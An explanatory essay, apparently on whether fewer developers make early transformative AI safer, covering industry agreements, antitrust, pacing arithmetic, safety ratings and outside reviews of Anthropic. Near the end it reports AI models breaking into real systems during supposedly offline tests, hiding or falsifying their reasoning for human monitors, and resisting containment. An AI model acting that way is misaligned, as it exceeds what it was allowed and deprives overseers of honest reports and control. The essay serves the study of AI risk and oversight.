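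| Agreement | Parties | Sharing information | Common standards | Limit on speed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| White House accord, September | Six companies | Regular meetings, but no duty to publish audits | Controls and audits, with minimum standards due in January | None |
| Paris Call, November | Ten companies, six countries | Alerts about serious incidents | Outside testing "where appropriate" | None |
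| Cryptography statement, December | Anthropic, OpenAI | Warning to the government, with methods withheld | Both switch to newer encryption by mid-2027 | None |

The companies have therefore started to share information and promised common standards, most of which they still have to write, but they have not agreed to slow down.

The three agreements give some support to the idea that small groups coordinate more easily. The two companies in the cryptography statement took specific steps together, the six in the accord accepted dates, and the larger group in Paris accepted neither dates nor limits. If ten companies had found the cryptographic weaknesses, any one of them could have undone the others' caution by publishing its methods. But the agreements cover different subjects, and the White House backed the accord, so the number of parties may not explain the difference. Withholding a dangerous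 discovery is also a much smaller sacrifice for a company than giving up its lead.

Some safety practices spread between companies without an agreement. Amodei asks people who join Anthropic because of one of its safety practices to tell the companies they turned down. He writes that once a few have done so, those companies almost always become more interested in the practice. This could work well for publishing risk reports or giving evaluators access. It is less likely to work for a slowdown, because a rival that also slows down gives up its chance to overtake.

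### Competition law

Amodei wrote that some useful forms of coordination between companies are "legally challenging" and will need government support. American courts normally treat an agreement between competitors to fix prices or limit output as illegal, regardless of any benefits. Arguing that the agreement improves safety may not help. In 1978 the Supreme Court ruled against a society of engineers that had banned its members from bidding against each other on price, even though the society argued that such bidding would lead to dangerous work.

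Companies have more freedom to agree on safety standards. Gan cites US Department of Justice guidance under which qualifying research ventures and standard-setting fall under the rule of reason, a more lenient test that weighs an agreement's benefits against its harm to competition. But the law firm Crowell & Moring has warned that the accord's regular meetings may raise antitrust concerns.

Having only a few leading companies makes an agreement to slow down practical, but it also gives a court more reason to object. If three companies out of fifty hold back a product, customers can go elsewhere, but they can't if the only three companies with the strongest models do so.

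A government can avoid the antitrust problem by limiting the pace of AI development by law, since companies that obey a law are not making an agreement with each other. Congress could instead exempt agreements on pacing from competition law. Either way, the leading companies would need legislators to act before they could safely agree to the slowdown that several of them say they want.

### Checking what rivals do

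A company could delay its public releases while its AI kept improving itself in the company's data centres. To detect this, inspectors would need to know how the company was using its chips, not just how many it had, because it could use the same chips to serve customers, study safety or train a stronger model.

Amodei's embedded evaluators would have a good chance of finding out, because they would see the training process as well as the finished model. He compares them to the supervisors who sometimes work alongside a bank's own staff. Fudenberg and Koh also recommend outside evaluators to stop companies from hiding their progress.

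The auditors in the White House accord only check safety controls, and the companies don't have to publish what the auditors find. OpenAI can't base a decision to slow down on an audit of Google that it never sees. To support an agreement on speed, auditors would also have to tell the other parties how strong a company's best internal model is, or how much computing power it devotes to making models more capable.

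Each developer needs its own team of evaluators with enough technical skill to notice when the company hides something, so an agreement among more developers requires more teams. METR, which Amodei names as an example, is one of the few organisations with experience of this work. Even with only three developers, one company's refusal to admit evaluators could make the other two doubt the arrangement.

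### What investors would lose

A company that stops trying to make its models more capable still has to pay for its chips and data centres. At the rate Epoch AI estimates for the third quarter of 2026, Anthropic spends about $13 billion on compute and infrastructure every four months. Some of that spending would still be useful, because the company could move chips from research to serving more customers. If it is short of computing power, a pause in research might even increase its revenue for a while.

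If Anthropic slowed down, investors would worry more about later years. Its valuation of around $1.2 trillion depends on profits it has yet to make, and those would look much less certain if a rival seemed about to overtake it. Because Anthropic is a public benefit corporation, its directors can legally weigh the public interest against shareholders' returns, so they could defend a decision to slow down. But lenders and shareholders could still put new money elsewhere.

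If all the leading companies slowed down together, none would lose customers to another, and their investors would lose much less than if one company slowed down alone. Investors might even gain if the companies could sell their existing models for longer without paying for new ones. This makes a joint slowdown easier for companies to accept, though competition authorities look for this kind of benefit when identifying cartels.

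### How much time a lead can buy

Suppose the leaders are L months ahead of the nearest company outside their agreement, and that company continues at its usual speed. If the leaders stop completely, it catches up after L months. If they go at half speed, it catches up after 2L months, but in that time the leaders make L months' worth of normal progress. However much the leaders slow down, they will have delayed their own progress by L months when the other company catches up.

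In July 2026, Moonshot's Kimi K3 was roughly four months behind the best American model. A lead of that size would let the leading companies slow down for about four months. They could slow down for longer only if they were willing to fall behind.

The followers might slow down too, even without joining. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *How to pace the US frontier*, point out that if American companies slowed down, Chinese companies would have weaker models to distil and worse algorithms to steal. Let c be the fraction of the leaders' slowdown that carries over to the followers. If c is 0.5 and the leaders reduce their speed by 40%, for example, the followers' speed falls by 20%. The extra time that the leaders gain before the followers draw level is then

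L ÷ (1 − c) months

| Share of the slowdown that carries over (c) | Time gained from a 4-month lead | Time gained from an 8-month lead |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4 months | 8 months |
| 0.25 | 5 months | 11 months |
| 0.5 | 8 months | 16 months |
| 0.75 | 16 months | 32 months |

The second column of results covers the case where the leaders' unreleased models are several months ahead of their public ones. For a four-month lead to yield the one to two years that Amodei hopes for, c would have to be between two-thirds and five-sixths. Nobody has measured c. Followers such as DeepSeek and Z.ai do a lot of original research, so values that high seem unlikely unless export controls also slow these companies down.

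These figures treat the leaders as a single company, but Anthropic and OpenAI are tied on Epoch AI's index, so if either stopped alone, it could lose its place within weeks. Bringing Meta and SpaceX into the agreement would add no time, because Moonshot would still catch up after four months. Including Moonshot as well would add at most about two months, because Alibaba and DeepSeek are close behind it.

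A pact among three or four American companies could therefore give them time to fix an urgent problem, such as a flaw found in a safety test, but not a year for research. Amodei's November essay refers to "a sizable number of actors" that can build powerful AI, which is far more than the handful in the argument for early AI.

A company that slows down until its lead is gone would resume work with a rival about level with it. In the model in *Racing to the Precipice*, a leader in that position has the strongest reason to neglect safety. So it matters a great deal whether the leading companies use up their few months of lead before or after AI becomes really dangerous.

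### Whether pacing protects incumbents

Critics have warned that government intervention would mainly protect the leading companies and their profits. Fudenberg and Koh cite the writer Cory Doctorow and the venture capitalist Ben Horowitz as examples. A company with billions in revenue can easily pay for auditors, evaluators and lawyers, but a start-up may not be able to. A law that also restricted open-weight models would remove some of the leaders' cheapest competitors. Horowitz's firm invests in start-ups, so it has its own interest in the outcome, as Anthropic does.

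Whether slowdown rules would protect the leading companies, as critics claim, depends mostly on which developers the rules cover. A speed limit on only the most capable models would hold back the leaders and let everyone else catch up. Requiring every developer of a large model to get a licence would help incumbents much more, especially if the size threshold stayed fixed while training became cheaper.

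Amodei's November proposals include some terms that a company seeking protection from competitors would probably leave out. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, quotes him saying that companies should remain liable for harm even if they comply with AI laws, and that states should be free to go further than a federal law in most areas. Mowshowitz agrees on both points, though he considers even Anthropic's idea of good safety practice "woefully inadequate". These terms would not remove the burden on smaller companies, but they are evidence against the view that the whole proposal is a way to shut out competitors.

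People who want AI early because fewer developers would be involved can't fully accept the usual reply to the critics, that a well-designed law need not keep newcomers out. They think keeping newcomers out helps make the world safer, so they have to argue that the added safety is worth the higher prices and greater private power that come with it.

### A government cap on risk

The AI Futures Project has proposed a system that would hold all companies to the same legal limit on risk, so that none would need to trust its rivals' promises. In a worked example from 2026, the government sets the limit and outside assessors estimate the risk from each company's AI. Each company submits a safety case, a structured argument that its system will not cause serious harm or escape human control. If the assessors are not convinced, the company has to stop until it has dealt with their concerns.

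Gan reports that the project guessed such a system would reduce the chance of catastrophe during takeoff from 75% to about 40%. If the three companies in the example share the 40% equally and their risks are independent, each has about a 16% chance of causing a catastrophe. With ten companies at 16% each, the total risk would be 82%. To keep it at 40%, a government would have to lower each company's limit to about 5%. A cap on each company's risk removes the need for rivals to agree, but it has to become much stricter as more developers join.

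Alek Westover raised two serious objections on the project's own blog at the end of November, in *Safety-case-based pacing is not the right way to pace right now* (2026). He argues first that a system that only blocks dangerous releases may act too late. For instance, thieves could steal a company's methods before it released anything. He compares the approach to driving towards a cliff and planning to brake near the edge, when the brakes may work less well than expected.

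Westover also objects that nobody yet knows, even in theory, how to show convincingly that a dangerously capable model is safe. The assessors would have to rely on judgement while under heavy pressure to let development continue. He expects that companies would keep taking the same risks, but with official approval. This would also be regulatory capture, though of a different kind from the one that worries Doctorow and Horowitz.

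A limit on speed would avoid part of this difficulty, because inspectors can measure computing power far more easily than the probability of a catastrophe. But it would slow a careful company as much as a careless one. In August, Lifland and colleagues offered several other ideas for slowing American companies, though they had spent only about a week on them and called them tentative. They also suggested that the United States might start with its own rules and extend them to other countries later. *AI 2040*, the project's longer plan, puts an international agreement first.

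### Whether more time would help

There may be little time to set up any of these arrangements. Daniel Kokotajlo, who leads the AI Futures Project and used to make forecasts for OpenAI, put the chance that companies will have automated AI research by the end of 2028 at about 50% (*Senate Testimony Sept 2026*).

Two years is enough time to reach voluntary agreements. The White House accord came nine weeks after the employees' letter, and its first deadlines came about three months after that. Two years might also be enough to pass a national law. California, New York and Illinois have already acted on transparency, and in June 2026 Amodei called for binding federal rules modelled on those for aircraft.

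A treaty with inspections would probably take longer than a private pact between companies. The Chemical Weapons Convention, which lets inspectors visit chemical plants, took years to negotiate and then more than four years to come into force after signing began in 1993. Inspecting AI would also require methods that are still at an early stage. If transformative AI came in ten or fifteen years, governments would have a realistic chance of finishing this work. They would probably have more developers to cover by then, but that would be a smaller problem for a treaty than for a private pact, because each government in the treaty could bind all the developers in its territory.

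Extra years before transformative AI help only if people use them. Campaigners called for a pause in early 2023, and the leading companies spent the next three years without agreeing to slow down. Then, in one summer, AI progress sped up and a swarm of AI agents attacked real organisations. Within weeks, the heads of rival companies were publicly supporting a slower pace. Seeing what AI had done seems to have influenced them more than having years to think about slowing down.

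If that pattern holds, the most valuable time for coordination is after AI has frightened people and before it is too powerful to control. The length of that period depends on the speed of takeoff. In 2023, Altman preferred short timelines and a slow takeoff, and the events of 2026 support wanting a slow takeoff much more than wanting short timelines. Shorter timelines would not lengthen the period, and they would leave governments less time to prepare the laws and inspection methods they would need once it began.

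## How careful today's leaders are compared with likely newcomers

The fourth step in the argument for early AI is that newcomers would be less careful than today's leaders. In 2023 the argument's supporters relied mostly on an impression that the leading companies respected safety. Ratings, outside reviews and leaks now allow a better comparison. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind take more precautions than the companies behind them, but they have weakened their strictest promises.

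### Signs of a careful company

"Safety culture" roughly means how seriously a company treats risk when nobody is forcing it to. Outsiders can't see this directly, but they can look for its effects. A careful company publishes the level of risk at which it would add safeguards or stop. It tests models before using or releasing them and lets independent experts check the results. It pays for safety staff and gives them enough computing power. It lets employees object without losing their jobs, and it delays a product when a test goes badly.

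Delays are the most convincing of these signs because they cost a company much more money than publishing a policy does. Safety spending would be a good sign too, but companies rarely disclose it and don't always keep their promises about it. In July 2023 OpenAI promised a fifth of the compute it had secured so far to research on controlling superintelligent AI, but it dissolved the team responsible ten months later.

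### How the companies score

The best-known comparison is the *AI Safety Index* (2026), published twice a year by the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns to reduce extreme risks from technology. For the July 2026 edition, the institute collected evidence on nine companies up to 3 June, using public documents and a survey of the companies. Seven outside experts then graded each company in six areas, which cover 37 indicators. A company's overall score is the average of its six area scores, out of a maximum of 4.3.

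| Company | Overall score | Has a safety framework | Whistleblower policy | Answered the survey | Current harms | Existential safety |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 2.66 (C+) | Yes | Published | Yes | B− | D+ |
| OpenAI | 2.28 (C) | Yes | Published | Yes | C | D+ |
| Google DeepMind | 2.01 (C) | Yes | Partly disclosed | Yes | C | D |
| Meta | 1.32 (D+) | Yes | Partly disclosed | Yes | D− | F |
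| Z.ai | 0.88 (D−) | No | None published | Yes | C− | F |
| Alibaba | 0.87 (D−) | No | None published | No | C− | F |
| xAI | 0.65 (F) | Yes | None published | No | F | F |
| DeepSeek | 0.47 (F) | No | None published | No | D− | F |
| Mistral | 0.33 (F) | No | None published | No | F | F |

The three companies with a claim to the strongest public model also have the three highest safety scores, averaging 2.3 compared with 0.8 for the other six. The three companies that failed, xAI, DeepSeek and Mistral, are also the three youngest, all founded in 2023. This is the best evidence for the fourth step.

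By the same scores, the careful group is already mixed with less careful companies. Nine companies are within about a year of the frontier, and the eight with grades average only 1.4. Early transformative AI would therefore come from a fairly careful group of developers only if takeoff is so fast that companies several months behind don't matter.

The leaders' advantage is smallest in "existential safety", the category with the highest stakes, which covers plans for controlling AI that matches or exceeds human abilities. No company scored above D+, and one reviewer called Anthropic's plan sensible but entirely inadequate. A company with a D+ plan may be safer than one with no plan, but if controlling dangerous AI takes a much better plan than that, it would matter little which of the two built it.

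The reviewers' comments are more informative than the letter grades. The reviewers found no evidence of a meaningful safety team at xAI, which is now part of SpaceX, and no procedure linking its published risk thresholds to decisions about releasing models. They said Mistral's leaders consistently play down the risks of frontier AI. Z.ai and Alibaba have dedicated safety teams but no published framework.

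Today's leaders also have gaps in their safety practices. OpenAI disclosed that its own staff had been using a model widely for some time before outsiders tested it. OpenAI's leadership can overrule its safety advisers, and it is unclear who at Google DeepMind could stop a release against the executives' wishes.

Their treatment of dissent is mixed. The institute credits Anthropic and OpenAI with publishing whistleblower policies, but its reviewers thought the records of OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and Alibaba fell short of their policies. They criticised Meta most sharply, for enforcing an agreement that stops a former employee from disparaging the company. The reviewers had heard of no such cases at DeepSeek, Z.ai or Mistral, possibly because staff there are content or because nobody has dared to complain.

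The Index doesn't cover Amazon or Moonshot. Amazon published a safety framework in February 2025, so it has at least made promises that outsiders can check. The missing grade for Moonshot matters more, because Moonshot is one of the strongest followers and so one of the companies most likely to join the leaders.

### What the ratings reward

The Future of Life Institute can't verify what companies tell it, so a secretive company will score badly however careful it is. The four companies that did not answer the survey took the last four places. The 37 indicators include answering the survey and endorsing the institute's 2025 statement against building superintelligence before scientists agree that it is safe. The institute wants the grades to put pressure on companies' reputations. Rewarding openness makes sense for that purpose, but it makes the grades less reliable as a measure of danger.

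Disclosure doesn't explain the whole gap, though. The grade for current harms depends partly on independent tests of how models behave, and a company can't improve its results on those tests by publishing more documents. If an F counts as zero, the three leaders are still about 1.4 points ahead of the other six in that area, compared with about 2 points in information sharing.

Chinese companies get their best grades on current harms, where Z.ai and Alibaba got a C−, one step below OpenAI and Google DeepMind. Chinese companies may score lower in other areas partly because they answer mainly to the state. American companies make voluntary promises, whereas Chinese ones must pass a security assessment before offering a chatbot to the public and can face fines of up to 5% of turnover. But no binding national rule in China explicitly addresses the extreme risks of frontier AI, and the reviewers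 described leaving those risks entirely to the government as "complete passivity".

SaferAI, another non-profit, rates how companies manage risk. In July 2025 it gave Anthropic 35%, OpenAI 33%, Meta 22%, Google DeepMind 20% and xAI 18%. Anthropic and OpenAI again scored highest, but Google DeepMind scored below Meta. These scores are older than the Index's, and the two ratings are not fully independent, since the Index uses SaferAI's indicators for one of its six areas. SaferAI's scores still suggest that there is less reason to think Google is unusually cautious than to think Anthropic is.

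Companies also differ in whether they let outsiders assess them. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI took part in METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), a trial assessment of the danger that AI agents working inside these companies might get out of control. Meta's participation fits its improved grade. Taking part is better evidence of care than publishing a policy, because the companies risked some embarrassment.

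Grades can also change quickly. According to Fortune (2025), xAI came fourth in the December 2025 edition and Meta sixth. In the July 2026 edition, Meta was fourth and xAI seventh. If companies' positions can change that fast, today's grades are very weak evidence of how careful either company will be in 2035.

### Promises that depend on rivals

In 2023 Anthropic promised in its Responsible Scaling Policy to pause training if its models became more dangerous than its safeguards could handle, whatever its competitors did. OpenAI and Google DeepMind later published similar policies. All three companies and Meta have since loosened their promises.

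In April 2025, OpenAI changed its policy to let it adjust its requirements if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI said it would first confirm that the risks had changed and publicly announce the adjustment. According to a reviewer for the Index, Google DeepMind has effectively dropped the pause commitments in earlier versions of its framework.

Anthropic's change drew the most criticism, because its promise had been the firmest. Version 3 of its policy, adopted in early 2026, no longer requires Anthropic to stop on its own. The company promises only to consider a pause, based partly on what its competitors are doing. One reviewer wrote that this retreat had "undermined safety frameworks across the board". Stuart Russell, a computer scientist on the panel, complained on the Future of Life Institute's website that companies had backed away from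 releasing new systems only when safety measures matched the systems' capabilities.

Anthropic changed the policy again within months. Its *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, includes new thresholds for automated AI research and for novel biological and chemical weapons. New thresholds aren't necessarily looser, and some revision is sensible in a field that changes this fast. But a threshold does little to restrain a company that can rewrite it whenever the company gets close to crossing it.

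Clauses that depend on rivals can reasonably be defended, because if Anthropic stopped alone while xAI and DeepSeek continued, the most powerful AI would soon belong to companies with failing grades. The more careless someone believes other developers are, the stronger this defence becomes. People who accept the fourth step therefore have a reason to excuse the leaders for not stopping, even though willingness to stop was part of what made the leaders seem careful.

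These clauses also link the number of developers to who they are. Suppose every company keeps its strictest safeguards only as long as all its close rivals do. If each of three companies is 90% likely to want to keep them, and their decisions are independent, there is a 73% chance (0.9³) that all three will keep them. The table shows what happens if the group grows or one member is careless.

| Group of developers | Chance that all keep their safeguards |
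|---|---|
| Three, each 90% likely to want to | 73% |
| Nine, each 90% likely to want to | 39% |
| Three, one of them only 20% likely to want to | 16% |
| Nine, one of them only 20% likely to want to | 9% |

In this example, replacing one careful company with a careless one does more harm than tripling the size of the group, although the percentages are invented and real companies wouldn't drop every safeguard because of one rival. A careless company can have this effect without displacing a leader if it is close enough for the leaders to worry about it. Judging by the Index, several such companies already exist.

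Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) suggests that companies' voluntary safety pledges began to weaken before governments had built a lasting replacement. If so, transformative AI developed in the next few years could arrive after the pledges have weakened but before laws have replaced them.

### Whether Anthropic is as careful as its reputation

Anthropic has the highest grades, so it is the best test of how much caution a leading company can maintain. Nathan Calvin of the advocacy group Encode published a list of criticisms in October, and Amodei replied at length. *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (Mowshowitz, 2026) sets out both sides.

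Calvin pointed to Anthropic's deals for $500 billion of compute, its heavy use of AI to speed up its own research and its weakened pause commitment. He also criticised a second, weaker policy that Anthropic wrote to comply with new laws, because it has no binding rules on how the company uses models internally. After its Claude models hacked real organisations, Anthropic told Congress in a letter that the cause was a technical misconfiguration rather than the models' goals. It later retracted part of the letter.

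Amodei answered by listing choices that had cost Anthropic money. It had supported a California safety law, SB 53, when regulation was unpopular. It had delayed its Mythos model, strictly limited answers about biology, refused to sell to companies based in China, and lost a Pentagon contract over surveillance and autonomous weapons. He accepted that the company had handled some matters badly, but defended the policy changes as necessary for flexibility.

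Mowshowitz agrees that these choices were expensive, and they are stronger evidence of caution than any written policy. Few of the other companies in the Index have a comparable record. But Amodei also argued that Anthropic influences the industry much more when it is at the frontier. A company that believes this will find it hard to give up its lead, though caution may eventually require it to.

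### What outside reviewers found

Anthropic has disclosed more of its failures than its rivals have of theirs. According to the blog post *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), the company raised its estimate of the risk from misaligned models from "very low" to "low". It also admitted that a gap in its filters against chemical and biological misuse had gone unnoticed for eleven months. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Risk Report*, discusses other admissions, including a case where unmonitored agents had access to sensitive resources.

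In METR's October *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) agreed that the risk of catastrophe from Anthropic's July models was probably low, mainly because the models weren't capable enough to cause one. They gave much less credit to Anthropic's safeguards or to its success in training the models to behave well.

They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment", and they were not confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher level of risk. Examples missing from the public version made them think Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. If limited capability keeps the models safe, that protection will disappear as the models improve, just when transformative AI would arrive.

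This was a fairly light review, based only on Anthropic's internal version of the report. Anthropic could have vetoed or redacted the review but did neither, and METR's conclusions stayed the same after the company read them. METR then got much closer access. The Japanese news report *アンソロピック、第三者評価機関METRの6人に社員並みの社内権限* (春夏冬, 2026) says that from mid-October six METR staff could use nearly the same internal tools as Anthropic's own risk team, and that the company had no veto over their risk analysis.

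In METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published in November, the reviewers looked more closely and again agreed that the risk had been low. But they thought Anthropic's models might already have crossed the company's early warning threshold for AI that automates AI research.

Anthropic also redacted most of the evidence that the reviewers had found most informative, according to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). The company said it was removing details that could help other developers speed up. That is a legitimate safety reason as well as a commercial one, but readers have to trust METR's judgement without seeing most of what it saw.

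Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, doubts that METR can restrain Anthropic at all, arguing that it has too few staff, is too close socially to the people it assesses, and has only the authority that Anthropic chooses to give it. METR acknowledges that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies. Its later reviews are evidence that it will publish criticism anyway, but Anthropic could still end the arrangement.

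Outside review can uncover problems even when the reviewers have no authority. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes four cases in which Claude models broke into real systems during tests that were supposed to run offline. Anthropic's first search, of about 141,000 records, found three. The fourth was in a group of records that the search had missed, which Anthropic found only while collecting material to send to METR. It then searched 481 million records and found no other case as serious. A company with no outside reviewers would probably have stopped searching after finding the first three.

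### Employees who think the strongest models are unsafe

The leaders now face a harder test of their caution. *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (Mills, 2026), an Axios report of 24 November, draws on more than two dozen people familiar with debates inside or around the two companies. They said many employees no longer believed the strongest internal models could be released safely. In internal tests, the models had been difficult or impossible to contain, and some had hidden their reasoning or written misleading versions of it for human monitors.

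Some insiders think researchers can solve these problems, while others want the companies to stop training new models. Several people with direct knowledge feared that executives would choose profit over safety, and employees at more than one company said their executives had lost touch with how serious the risks were.

OpenAI replied that it had adopted new safety requirements that could slow its releases. Anthropic said that keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe, and that the company might slow down or hold back even if doing so hurt its own interests. Its spokesperson added that it had delayed the early training of a recent model to improve security.

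The sources are anonymous, and two dozen people can't show what most employees think. Still, the report fits both sides of the argument. Both companies have held back powerful models they could presumably have sold, as a careful company should, but they built those models before they knew how to control them.

Withholding a model may also improve safety less than it appears to. If a company keeps its best model for its own research, the public can't misuse it, but the model can still escape, sabotage research or help build a more dangerous successor. The Index's reviewers found that companies examine internal use far less thoroughly than public releases. Outsiders who judge a company's caution by which models it withholds could therefore miss the greatest danger.

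### Why newcomers might be less careful

A company that is behind has a strong reason to spend its limited money and staff on catching up. In the race experiments with people, players who had fallen behind took slightly more risks, though the effect was uncertain. A follower can also use distillation to copy much of a leading model's skill without copying its safeguards. It still has to do its own safety testing, and it has less time and money for that.

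The reasons for entering the field have changed too. Before ChatGPT, few investors expected artificial general intelligence soon, and many of the people who tried to build it had thought about its dangers for years. A company that enters now may just want to make money. This would explain the low grades of the three companies that began in 2023, though the sample is small and their location and secrecy could also explain the grades.

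But a follower's current grade may not predict how it would behave if it took the lead. The Index grades every company by the same standard, even though weaker models need fewer precautions. Anthropic has added safeguards as its models have become more dangerous, and followers could do the same. Z.ai has already delayed releasing one model's weights to work on safety. The clearest counterexample is xAI, which was close to the frontier by July 2026 and still had a failing grade.

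### Why they might be more careful

Later entrants would start with more knowledge about safety. The leaders choose to publish much of their safety research but guard the methods that make models more capable. A company founded in 2035 could use ten more years of tests, monitoring tools and lessons from accidents without paying for the original research. If good safety methods become cheap and standard, even a company that cares little about risk might use them, as a new airline uses standard maintenance procedures.

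Newcomers would also face more regulation, including the transparency rules in California and New York, an Illinois law that requires independent audits, and the EU's AI Act. These laws matter most for companies that wouldn't take precautions voluntarily, so they could narrow the gap in caution between leaders and newcomers even if they had little effect on the leaders.

Mistral came last in the Index even though it is based in the EU, which has some of the strictest AI law, so strict law doesn't immediately make a company careful. But the institute collected its evidence before important compliance deadlines. A better test will be whether Mistral publishes a safety framework and improves its testing once regulators can punish it for not doing so.

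Some founders start new companies because they think existing ones are careless. Anthropic, for example, was founded in 2021 and now has the best safety grades. A rule that kept the number of developers at its 2020 level would have excluded Anthropic. Safe Superintelligence also began with safety as its stated purpose, but it has released no model for reviewers to assess.

However, founders' intentions don't reliably predict how careful their companies will be. OpenAI's founders wanted to ensure that powerful AI would benefit humanity, and some of its researchers later left to start Anthropic. Elon Musk had warned for years that AI could destroy civilisation before he founded xAI, which now has a failing grade. Each company also added to the competition it had hoped to make safer.

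### Who listens to outside safety researchers

If transformative AI arrives late, a state project might be among those building it, and Taylor and MacAskill expect safety researchers to have less influence over such a project than over today's companies. Examples of their influence over companies in 2026 include METR staff working inside Anthropic, five companies answering the Future of Life Institute's survey, and employees worried about unreleased models speaking to journalists.

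A secret government project could cut off most of these channels. Outsiders would need security clearances to see the models, and the government could prosecute staff who spoke to the press. Companies compete for the same few experts, many of whom care about safety, which gives them some bargaining power. A researcher who disagreed with the leaders of a government project might have no rival employer to go to.

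Influence over companies is also limited, because it depends on executives' goodwill, as Gyges argues about METR. So far it has not stopped the leaders from weakening their promises. A legislature could give inspectors the power to halt a state project, a power that no outside reviewer has at Anthropic. But a government that believed it was racing a rival country would probably not grant it.

This advantage of an early date also depends on companies remaining in charge. If a government took over a leading developer, outside researchers could lose their access just before the most important decisions, even if transformative AI came in 2028.
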